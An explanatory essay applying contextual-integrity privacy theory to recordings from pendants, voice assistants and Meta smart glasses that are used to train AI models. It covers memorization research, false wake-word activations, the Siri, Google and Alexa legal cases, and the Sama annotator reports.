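# Ambient conversation capture and the contextual integrity of data used to train AI assistants

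## Contextual integrity and the path from a spoken remark to a trained model

Ambient capture means recording, transcribing or summarising what happens around a device without a separate request for each remark. Wearable recorders, home speakers, smart glasses and meeting software all do some of this. Their records contain many incidental disclosures, which are personal details that enter a record made for another purpose. A company that holds such records can also train AI models on them. This is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one the data was collected for. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is an influential way to judge secondary uses. On her account, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the social setting in which people shared the information.

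Suppose a dinner guest mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. The host is wearing a pendant that records conversations so that he can search them later, and it picks up her remark. An app on his phone transcribes the recording and uploads the transcript to the company that sells the pendant, where a reviewer reads a passage to check the transcription. Engineers add the transcript to a training set, and a training run adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit that set. Months later, a stranger types the guest's name into the company's assistant, and the reply mentions her illness.

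The example is invented, and a real product may stop at any of these steps, but devices like this exist. According to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*, Amazon bought the maker of an AI wristband in 2025, Meta bought a start-up with a conversational pendant that December, and consumers have bought more than two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. The article also warns that recordings of the people around a wearer will eventually train AI systems, but it names no product that does this, so the claim needs to be checked for each product. The guest at the dinner is a bystander, a person whose words or image enter a device or service that someone else uses.

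### Describing a flow

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, started from public surveillance, which older theories of privacy handled poorly because the people being watched were already in view. She proposed that both gathering information and passing it on must suit the setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), an early exposition, calls these requirements norms of appropriateness and norms of distribution. A guest at the dinner can appropriately tell friends about an illness, but a friend who then told the guest's employer would break a norm of distribution.

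Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) uses a single kind of rule, the context-relative informational norm, which governs who may pass what information to whom and on what terms. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters for such a norm: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five, is the condition under which information passes on, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, for money, or because a law requires it. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) compares it to a sluice gate and illustrates all five parameters with a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the information is a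 credit report, and the transmission principle is the applicant's signed waiver. A description that omits any of the five is ambiguous, because people will fill the gap differently.

Changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, applied this to chatbot companies that report users to the police. They split the process into five stages and noted what changed at each. The table applies the same method to the remark at dinner, with bold type marking each value that differs from the row above.

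| Step | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark at the table | Guest | Host and other diners | Guest | Diagnosis, in speech | In confidence, among friends |
| Microphone | Guest | **Host, as owner of the recording** | Guest | **Sound recording of her voice** | **Automatic, perhaps without her knowledge** |
| Transcript | **Host, through the app** | Host, as owner of the recording | Guest | **Searchable text** | **Kept until the host deletes it** |
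| Company server | Host, through the app | **Company** | Guest | Searchable text | **Under terms that the host accepted** |
| Human reviewer | **Company** | **Employee or contractor** | Guest | Searchable text | **To check quality, under staff rules** |
| Training set | Company | **Model developers, in the company or outside it** | Guest | **Training example, perhaps without her name** | **To improve models** |
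| Model weights | **Model developers** | **Whoever runs the model** | Guest | **Numbers, perhaps with a trace of the remark** | **As part of a product** |
| Reply | **Whoever runs the model** | **Stranger** | Guest | **Sentence about her health** | **On request, to any user** |

The guest is the subject in every row but the sender only in the first two. After that, other people decide where her diagnosis goes. If she had mentioned a hereditary disease, her relatives would be subjects too. The microphone row already involves a loss of reciprocity. Nissenbaum's 2019 article discusses a street camera whose defenders point out that any passer-by could see the same people. She replies that the camera removes reciprocity because the people in the picture can no longer see who is watching them. A guest at a table can normally see who is listening, but a pendant microphone removes that ability even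 if nobody ever plays the recording.

The table's distinction between the device and the company also matters. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Participants pictured two recipients for the same disclosure, a conversation partner that would not judge them and a company that would keep the data, and they applied opposite norms to the two. They were talking about themselves to a product they had chosen, whereas a dinner guest may have neither recipient in mind.

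### From a broken norm to a verdict

Nissenbaum's method of judging a practice has two stages, which *Privacy in Context* sets out as a heuristic of nine steps. An evaluator describes the practice as a flow of information, identifies the setting, the actors and the transmission principles, and compares them with entrenched norms, the ones people already live by. If the new practice changes the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle, it is a prima facie violation, which means it is presumed wrong unless someone can justify it. Every row of the table after the first is a prima facie violation by this test. Many harmless new practices would be too, and Nissenbaum concedes that a theory that stopped at this test would be inherently conservative.

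The later stage therefore compares the old practice with the new one in three layers. The evaluator asks how each practice affects the interests of the people involved, then how it fares by moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally how well it serves the purposes of the setting. The third layer is the distinctive one. In Nissenbaum's 2019 account, medical confidentiality protects the health of patients and others as well as patients' feelings, because patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away. The third layer can also count against the patient. Nissenbaum accepts that doctors must report certain infectious diseases to health officials, because reporting serves the purposes of health care.

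For the dinner, the layers support different conclusions about different rows. The host gains a searchable memory of the evening, the company gains speech data, and later users may get better transcription. The guest gets little or nothing and carries the risk that an employer learns of her illness, which is a poor distribution of risks and benefits. As for the purposes of the setting, friends confide in each other at dinner because they expect the talk to stay among them, and a guest who expects it to be repeated will say less. These are strong reasons against the training row. They are weaker against the microphone row if the host is hard of hearing and uses the device for live captions, which Scientific American lists among the uses of smart glasses. But the need for captions does not justify training. Cheon and colleagues insist on the same separation in police referral, where a justified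 warning to prevent violence does not by itself justify using the conversation to punish the speaker.

In *Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish three results of comparing an information flow with existing norms: the flow conforms to a norm, breaches one, or falls into a lacuna, where no norm applies. Both a breach and a lacuna require a full evaluation. The dinner has features of both. Nissenbaum's 2015 article names the informal social gathering as a setting with few explicit rules, unlike a court or a hospital, and there is no long-standing convention about training language models on dinner conversation. But people do get angry when a friend repeats a confidence, which suggests that an existing norm applies. The classification can decide a close case, because the company must overcome a presumption in favour of the old norm if the flow is a breach, but only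 has to come out well in the evaluation if it falls into a lacuna. Surveys help to establish which norms people hold, and *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) is one attempt.

Relying on entrenched norms is a weakness in the procedure, because norms may be entrenched because they suit the powerful. Nissenbaum anticipates this objection in 2019 and answers it mostly with the hope that the evaluation will expose such cases. Companies can also change the norms. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a 2026 meeting of researchers who use the theory, where Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which organisations shape people's expectations until a questionable flow looks acceptable. In the *Interactive Glossary*, the analysis ends without an evaluation if a flow conforms to existing norms, so if pendants became ordinary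 enough at dinner parties, recording might pass without anyone having shown that it was good for the guests. However, Nissenbaum's 2019 text also allows an evaluator to weigh a practice directly, without first finding an older one to compare it with.

### Secrecy and consent

For Nissenbaum, the guest's remark can still deserve privacy protection after a whole table has heard it, because she does not equate privacy with secrecy. The number of people who know a fact matters less to her than who they are and on what terms they learned it. Her 2019 example contrasts ten people who each glimpse a shopping cart with one party that records and stores its contents. She also thinks that equating privacy with secrecy makes privacy look like an obstacle by definition, since almost anything useful requires information to move. Sophia Wushanley challenged this at the 2026 symposium, arguing that privacy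 disputes often do come down to whether information should flow or stop, and that defenders of privacy could admit this while pursuing other goods too. In the dinner case, the disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides can want the remark kept out of the training set. They differ over whether the guest had already given up some privacy by speaking.

The host's consent cannot stand in for the guest's, because only he accepted the company's terms. Even his own consent is weaker than it appears. Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) describes a transparency paradox: a notice that covers every data flow and exception is too long for anyone to read or understand, and a short one omits details that would change a person's mind. She observes that patients also sign surgical consent forms they only half understand. But medical training, licensing and professional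 codes help protect those patients, while an online consent form has no such safeguards behind it.

Asking the guest directly for consent would be better but still incomplete. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts two friends about her divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages from a dataset would not remove her news, because one friend wrote about it to the other. Similarly, a pendant company could honour the guest's objection by erasing her voice from the recording and still have the host's question, an hour later, about what to cook for a friend with multiple sclerosis. Brown and colleagues conclude that individuals cannot give informed consent to language-model training, both because other people's text contains their information and because researchers were still working out the size of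 the risks. Nissenbaum still includes consent as one of many transmission principles. It may be necessary, sufficient, or both, depending on the norm.

### What training does with the remark

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that the tokens which actually came next become more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity they reduce is

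−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

summed over every position t. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to each token in turn. If the dinner transcript is in the collection, one of those many small adjustments makes "multiple sclerosis" likelier after the guest's name and the word "has". Most of what lasts from such adjustments is general: how people talk over food, which words tend to follow a diagnosis. The trouble is that some of it can be specific.

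Supervised fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples, each pairing an input with the reply the model should give. A company that sells summaries might pair the dinner transcript with a good summary. Developers commonly compute the error only on the reply, so the model is trained to reproduce the diagnosis mainly if the summary mentions it. Anyone who writes or corrects the summary also reads the remark.

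In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model produces several summaries of the transcript without a reference answer, a human rater or another program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A score carries much less detail about the guest than the transcript does, but it can still shape the model's behaviour. If raters reward completeness, for example, the model may come to include health details in every summary. It would then be failing to respect context without having stored anyone's secrets, which is why *Privacy Collapse* (2026) separates the two problems. Its experiments showed that fine-tuning on benign, high-quality data can damage a model's handling of context, even with no attacker involved.

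Training also differs from an assistant's memory feature. Taheri and colleagues describe memory as information that persists from one conversation into later ones, so what a user discloses for one task remains available for others. Such a feature typically stores text and gives it to the model again when the same user returns. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and someone can delete the stored entry, whereas information learned in training has no comparable entry in the weights to delete.

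Memorization is the storage in those weights of information specific to particular training examples. Researchers define it in competing ways, as *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) points out, partly because some worry about copyright and others about personal data. Regurgitation is output that reproduces memorized text, whether or not anyone was looking for it. Extraction is the recovery of training data by querying the model, usually on purpose. Membership inference, a weaker attack, establishes only that a given record was in the training set. This can still harm a patient if the set comes from a clinic, because being in it may reveal their illness.

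Brown and colleagues review early evidence that all this happens. An extraction attack on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, recovered a person's full name, address and phone number, and larger versions of the model memorized more. They add that models are especially prone to memorize atypical examples, which puts a named private person with an uncommon illness at greater risk. They also cite an attack on models trained on de-identified clinical notes, in which more than 4 per cent of the generated sentences with a patient's name also contained one of that patient's true conditions. Common conditions will sometimes match by chance, so this figure alone does not show how much the models had memorized.

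Looking only for exact copies of training text misses memorized text that the model has reworded. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that models can slightly change memorized text while keeping its content. Rewording doesn't protect a secret, because a paraphrase such as "She was diagnosed with MS" tells a stranger everything the original sentence did.

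### Wrongful reuse and leakage

The guest can be wronged in two ways along this path. Wrongful reuse occurs if the company trains on her remark against the norms under which she spoke. Leakage occurs if the model later reveals the remark to someone who should not have it. Either can happen without the other. A company might train on the dinner transcript and release a model that never repeats any of it. Or the guest might donate her recordings to speech research on condition that nobody outside the laboratory learns what she said. Training on them would then respect her terms, but a reply that disclosed her illness to a stranger would violate them.

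Brown and colleagues argue that training a model for public use on text not intended for that degree of publicity violates the expectations attached to the text, even if the model never reproduces it. Their argument is most convincing when new people, such as reviewers or an outside developer, read the remark during the process. The violation is less obvious when a company already holds the transcript legitimately, to provide the host's search function, and then trains on it in-house. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information may all be the same, and only the use has changed.

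None of the five parameters covers how data is used. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that her collaborator Anupam Datta had urged her to add a parameter for use. She was increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules would forbid the two firms from sharing it. Cheon and colleagues get much the same result by including the purpose in the transmission principle, as the dinner table above does. Text supplied "to generate responses" then flows under a new principle once the company screens it for danger. Some change of this kind is necessary because otherwise a company could reuse anything already on its servers and the analysis would show no new flow.

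Leakage and lack of permission require different remedies. Removing names, limiting how much any one record can affect the weights, and filtering replies all reduce leakage, but none of them gives the company permission to use the remark. A release form signed by the guest could give permission, but it would not stop the model from memorizing her diagnosis. To address both problems, Brown and colleagues propose training language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This rule would exclude the dinner transcript regardless of what the host had agreed to, along with nearly everything else that ambient devices record.

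## Home voice assistants: accidental recordings and the Alexa order

A voice assistant in a kitchen speaker or a phone should record only what follows a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", unlike a recording pendant, whose owner wants a record of the whole evening. The assistant sometimes mistakes other speech for the wake word and sends part of a private conversation to the company's servers.

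### How a device decides to record

A home voice assistant's microphone is always on. The device keeps the most recent sound in a short, continually overwritten local buffer, and a small program checks it for the wake word. Audio normally leaves the device only after the program finds a match.

Apple's *Hey Siri*, an engineering article from 2017, describes the steps on an iPhone. The phone divides the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and feeds about twenty of them at a time, or 0.2 seconds, to a neural network. The network estimates how well the sound fits each of about twenty classes, which cover the parts of the phrase "Hey Siri", silence and all other speech. A running score then tracks whether the right sounds have come in the right order:

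F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for the i-th sound of the phrase at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on that sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on to it from the previous one. Taking the larger of the two options lets both slow and quick speakers score well. If the score for the last sound passes a threshold, a larger network on the phone's main processor repeats the check. If that also succeeds, the phone sends the audio to Apple. A server then checks the opening words again. If it detects "Hey Seriously", for example, it cancels the activation, but the audio has already left the phone.

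No threshold can eliminate both missed commands and false activations. A mumbled "Hey Siri" from across the room may score lower than a clear "Hey, Charity" from a television, so any threshold that accepts the first will also accept the second. Lowering the threshold catches more real commands but causes more false activations. False activations are also hard to avoid because the device listens for so long. With a new score every hundredth of a second, one false activation in a week of continuous listening amounts to one error in about 60 million scores. Apple's engineers needed thousands of hours of test audio to estimate rates that low. They also made the phone more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, in case the user repeats the phrase. Companies have some reason to favor a lower threshold, because users notice a missed command at once and may never notice a false activation.

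### How often devices mishear

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) tested seven smart speakers that ran Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri or Microsoft's Cortana. They put the speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows. They did this twice in the United States and twice in the United Kingdom, where they left out the Cortana speaker. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' indicator lights and examined network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the log of recordings in the user's account. They counted an activation as false if the wake word did not appear in the captions within 20 seconds of the activation.

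The highest rate was 0.95 false activations per hour, from a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during the drama *Riverdale*. Most combinations of device and show had much lower rates. Across all the shows, the worst device in the American test activated falsely at 54 different points, or at most 0.4 times per hour, and a third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" never exceeded 0.18 per hour on any show. Typical false activations lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted 10 seconds or more. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the account logs matched the camera's record more than 96 per cent of the time, so a false activation nearly always left a recording on a server.

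These figures are several years old, and households have fewer voices and longer silences than television, so the triggers are more informative than the rates. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues found more than 1,000 sequences that set off speakers by mistake, including "election" for Alexa and "a city" for Siri. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, most false activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays, so owners could not just learn which phrases to avoid. Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and low voices seemed to cause more false activations. People the software understands poorly may therefore also be recorded by accident more often.

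### The five parameters of an accidental recording

"I can't live here" was one of the phrases that woke an Echo set to answer to "Computer". If a woman says this to her husband during a quarrel at home, she is the sender and he is the only intended recipient. After the false activation, the device sends her words to Amazon. The company and any employee who later plays the recording then become recipients too. The subjects are the couple and anyone else they mention. The information type changes from a remark about a marriage to an audio file and a transcript.

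The transmission principle changes most. The couple speak to each other in confidence, while a household expects a voice assistant to send sound out of the home only when someone uses the wake word to ask for something. An accidental recording violates that expectation. Few settled norms cover a pendant at a dinner party, but the companies that sell voice assistants set this norm themselves and taught it to their customers, so the recording breaks even the product's own rules. As at the dinner, the owner's consent to the terms does not cover anyone else in the room.

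Such a breach would be minor if the company deleted the recording as soon as it noticed the mistake. The lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa concern what the companies did with recordings after obtaining them.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

The Siri case began with a Guardian report in July 2019. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, an anonymous Apple subcontractor who reviewed recordings to judge whether Siri had activated correctly told the newspaper that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio. Device owners sued over the accidental recordings and the sharing of them with contractors, and also alleged that the recordings were used to target advertising. The Record reported that Apple acknowledged contractors had listened to Siri audio. Thurrott's *Apple Says It Never Used Siri Recording For Advertising Purposes* notes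 that the company denied wrongdoing. In *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), Apple also denied ever using Siri data to build marketing profiles.

Apple settled *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for $95 million, and a judge gave final approval in September 2025. Class members could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page about "Improve Siri", the setting through which users opt in to sharing recordings, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025).

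The Google case bears more directly on training. The plaintiffs alleged that Google used recordings from false activations, which they called "False Accepts", to improve Google Assistant's speech recognition, and that it disclosed recordings to outside reviewers. Google denied all the allegations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the court had not decided who was right. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge approved the $68 million deal on 13 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims.

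Judging by the payments, the litigation protected device buyers best. Rijo gives expected payments of roughly $18 to $56 for people who bought Google devices, and about $2 to $10 for people who claimed only that Google had recorded them or shared their recordings. In 2022 the court had let the buyers proceed as a class on contract and unfair-competition claims, but it had refused to certify a class for false activations or one for human review. People with only privacy claims became a class through the settlement. That class includes people who live with a Google Assistant user, but a visitor qualifies only if she or someone in her own household has an account. The Siri class is likewise limited to people who have owned or bought a Siri device. A guest who meets neither requirement gets nothing from either settlement, however much of her conversation the device recorded.

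Because both cases settled, neither produced a ruling on whether a company may train on accidental recordings.

### The Alexa case

The case against Amazon mostly concerned recordings that users had made deliberately. The Department of Justice brought it on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and set out the allegations in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Alexa saved each request as an audio file and a transcript, and Amazon kept both indefinitely by default, even after a user had abandoned the account. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. In September 2019, two months after receiving a formal demand for information from the FTC, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months but left indefinite storage as the default.

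Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording, the play button and the text disappeared from the app, but Amazon erased only the audio. It kept the transcript and went on using such transcripts to improve its products. For about a year from August 2018, some 30,000 employees also had access to users' voice recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it.

The department said that children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, so children's recordings gave Amazon "a valuable data bank for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children". It claimed that Amazon had misled users about deletion and had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, not that such training was unlawful in itself. The Act forbids keeping a child's information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it. That rule resembles a transmission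 principle, since it ties continued possession to the original purpose.

According to the FTC's account of the case for businesses, Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, requires Amazon to honour requests to delete voice recordings and their transcripts. Amazon must also find child profiles that have been idle for 18 months and delete the children's information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns. The duty to delete adults' voice data does not cover recordings that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information, because the order excludes them from its definition of "Voice Information". A child's voice recording counts as personal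 information even without such a link.

### Amazon's change in 2025

On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings off its servers. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that the option had worked on only three Echo models, for American customers using English, and that by Amazon's count fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers used it. Amazon said that its new generative AI features depended on cloud processing. According to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, Amazon had still received a text transcript of each command when the option was on.

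Amazon moved the affected customers from a setting that limited who received their audio to "Don't save recordings", which limits what Amazon may do with the audio it receives. Users have to trust Amazon to discard the data, which the government said it had failed to do before 2019. The new setting also disables personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025).

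### Whether better recognition justifies the reuse

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings indefinitely: answering commands, letting parents review them, and improving recognition. The department replied that answering a command takes a few seconds and that parental review does not require permanent storage. It only asserted that improving recognition did not require indefinite retention. That is plausible, but the complaint needed to support the claim better, because developers can also use old recordings to train and compare new models.

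Apple's article gives an engineering reason for using real speech. Its engineers recorded test phrases in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants, but still found it hard to predict users' experience from these tests, so they sampled real activations every week to estimate how often Siri turned on by mistake. Accidental recordings are especially useful because a detector can be trained on its own mistakes, but a person may have to listen to a recording to know that it was a mistake. The subcontractor in the Siri case was doing this kind of checking, so some of the human review that upset users could also have helped to reduce accidental recording.

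Companies can find many false triggers without using private conversations, as Dubois and colleagues did with television. Such audio helps least with children, quiet speakers and people with unusual accents, whose speech is also the hardest to recognise. Volunteers from those groups could fill much of the gap, and Apple's opt-in setting is one way to recruit them. The need for better recognition is a reason to collect some household speech with permission, but a much weaker reason to keep everyone's recordings by default or to train on conversations sent by accident.

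### What deletion can undo

The Alexa order's definition of "Data Product" includes any model developed using voice information or children's personal information. Amazon may not use deleted information of either kind to create or improve a data product, but the same clause expressly does not limit Amazon's use of data products created before the deletion.

Suppose Amazon trains a speech model in March on a child's recordings, and her parents have them deleted in June. Amazon must erase the files and leave them out of later training runs, but it can keep using the March model. The order does not specify whether Amazon may build a new model from it. Amazon would not use the deleted files in the new training run, but the new model would start with whatever the March model had learned from them.

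Deletion still stops employees from playing the recordings and keeps them out of future training sets, but it doesn't change the March model's weights. A stricter order could have required Amazon to discard the March model and train a replacement without her recordings. That would remove their influence, but it would be expensive if Amazon had to do it for every request. The deletion term in the Siri settlement, as *$95M Apple Siri Settlement* describes it, also covers recordings but not models trained on them.

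How much this matters depends on the model. The smallest "Hey Siri" detector had five layers of 32 units and produced only a score, so it had little capacity to store a conversation and could not output one. A language model trained on the same household's transcripts could memorize a sentence and output it to a stranger, and a clause like the one in the Alexa order would let the company keep using the model after deleting the transcripts.

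## Meta's smart glasses: recordings of bystanders as training data

Like home speakers, smart glasses have microphones, but they also have cameras, and people wear them outside the home. Meta sells them with the eyewear company Luxottica under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. According to MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, worldwide sales passed seven million pairs in 2025. The camera faces away from the wearer, so most of the people it records have never accepted Meta's terms for the glasses.

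### What Meta collects and what the wearer can refuse

A wearer activates Meta AI, the assistant, by saying "Hey Meta" or holding a touchpad. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), effective from 22 July 2025, Meta transcribes the audio to carry out the request. By default, it then stores the audio and transcript for up to a year to improve its products and train its speech technology. The recording includes background sound, which may be somebody else's conversation. Trained reviewers help with this work, for example by checking whether the glasses played the next song when the wearer asked. Meta changes the pitch of the recordings they hear, which disguises the voices but leaves the words intact, including names.

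The same notice lets owners of Ray-Ban Stories, an earlier model, turn storage off and keep using voice commands. Meta removed that option for American owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2025, as The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default* reported. Ray-Ban Meta owners can delete individual recordings in the app or give up voice control altogether. Meta promises not to use a deleted recording for further improvements, but the notice does not mention models already trained on it. The default may be different in Europe. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes a policy under which Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent.

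Meta also stores recordings from accidental activations, and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake. If its systems don't detect the mistake, Meta can keep the recording for a year like any other.

The voice notice does not cover pictures. In 2025 Meta's spokesman Albert Aydin told The Verge that the company was not using photos and videos from the glasses for training, including those taken by voice command. They stay on the wearer's phone unless the wearer shares them with a Meta service, whose own policy then applies. But the glasses also take pictures to answer questions. If a wearer says "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the camera captures a frame and the assistant analyses it. According to UploadVR, an update that let wearers ask such questions more naturally also made a false activation far more likely to result in an unintended picture. In the United States and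 Canada, a continuous conversation mode called Live AI can also capture video clips.

The table combines the 2025 notice with Meta's public statements about pictures.

| What the glasses capture | Storage | Use in improving Meta's products | What the wearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request, with background sound | Audio and transcript, by default, for up to a year | Yes, with machine learning and human reviewers | Delete it later, or turn voice control off |
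| Accidental voice activation | The same, until 90 days after Meta detects the mistake | Not excluded before deletion | Delete it sooner, if the wearer notices it |
| Photo or video taken on purpose | On the wearer's phone | No, unless the wearer shares it with a Meta service | Keep it on the phone |
| Picture or clip captured for a question to Meta AI | On Meta's servers, for a period that the voice notice does not set | Yes, and contractors may review it | Avoid such questions, or turn voice control off |

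Meta told Fortune (2026) that photos and videos remain private unless the user chooses to share them. That can be true of the pictures on a wearer's phone even if a reviewer sees a frame from the same camera. A wearer who asks the glasses about a plant probably doesn't realize that this may share a photograph, and one whose glasses are activated by a misheard remark has not chosen to share anything.

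### The Swedish investigation

On 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that data annotators in Nairobi were watching private footage from the glasses. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta. Annotators draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them, so that a model can learn to recognise similar objects. They also correct transcripts and check whether the assistant answered properly.

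Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* describes an investigation in which reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at different levels, all of whom asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. Some had worked on projects other than the glasses. The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees and visited ten eyewear shops in Sweden, where staff gave contradictory answers and many believed all the data stayed in the wearer's app. The reporters' tests showed that it did not. Meta took two months to reply to their questions, and then mostly referred them to its terms of use and privacy policy.

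Annotators told the newspapers that they had seen people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, as well as bank cards and the pornography that some wearers were watching. The transcripts included conversations about crimes and protests. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one worker said of the people in the videos. In one clip, a man had left the glasses on a bedside table, and his partner undressed in front of them without knowing that they were recording. As a bystander, she depended on him for any protection the app's choices could offer.

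Former Meta employees said sensitive material was not supposed to be used for training and that software automatically blurred faces before annotators saw them. The annotators said some faces remained visible, and a former Meta employee agreed that the algorithms sometimes missed faces and bodies, especially in difficult light. Bedrooms are often dark at night, so the software may fail most often in the most private footage. Even if the software blurred every face, a person's acquaintances could still recognize them from a tattoo, a living room or a name on a bank card.

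The evidence is testimony, and the reports give no figure for how often such clips appeared. But Meta did not deny the main point. Its spokesperson said the company sometimes uses contractors to review content people share with Meta AI, after filtering it to protect privacy. It is uncertain how much intimate footage gets through the filter and how much of that footage Meta uses in training.

Less than two months after publication, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to a BBC report summarised in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Human review continued after the contract ended, and in September Meta still said that it might review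 what people send to its assistant.

### Regulators and senators

Regulators in the United Kingdom and Kenya opened inquiries after the investigation, and a member of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority, told the newspapers that if Meta is legally responsible for the data, European protections must also apply to its subcontractors abroad. In August a German nonprofit filed a criminal complaint (Shanklin, 2026, *German nonprofit files criminal complaint over Meta smart glasses privacy*). Two Democratic senators in the United States began their own investigation in late October. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that it covers the recording of both users and bystanders and the use of those recordings to train models.

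Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer (Gen 1) glasses and published its findings in September 2026. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority concluded that AI training on recordings of bystanders cannot rest on consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that lets a company process some personal data without consent. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the authority found no active facial recognition but concluded that the hardware was designed to support it.

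### The lawsuit and its bystander amendment

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California, who had bought the glasses, sued Meta and Luxottica in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over how the glasses were advertised. They said Meta had promised a product "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without telling buyers that contractors might watch their recordings. They also complained that nobody could use the AI features without sending data to Meta, so a buyer who objected was left with ordinary sunglass frames costing $299 to $799. That seems exaggerated, since the glasses can still take photos at the press of a button, but a buyer who objects does lose the assistant.

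Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, increased the number of named plaintiffs to 19 and separated buyers from users. Buyers say they paid too much for a product that did not protect their privacy, and users say Meta intercepted and passed on their private moments without consent. The complaint alleges that Sama's annotators received Bartone's recordings, but only "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for allegations they cannot yet prove from personal knowledge. Even the owner of the glasses cannot see which of her recordings a reviewer has watched.

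A further amendment on 31 August added plaintiffs who had never bought or worn the glasses. They object both to the capture of their faces, bodies and voices and to what Meta then did with the recordings. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, quotes their claim that "no bystanders anywhere" had any opportunity to consent to the recordings being reviewed, labelled and used in Meta's AI systems.

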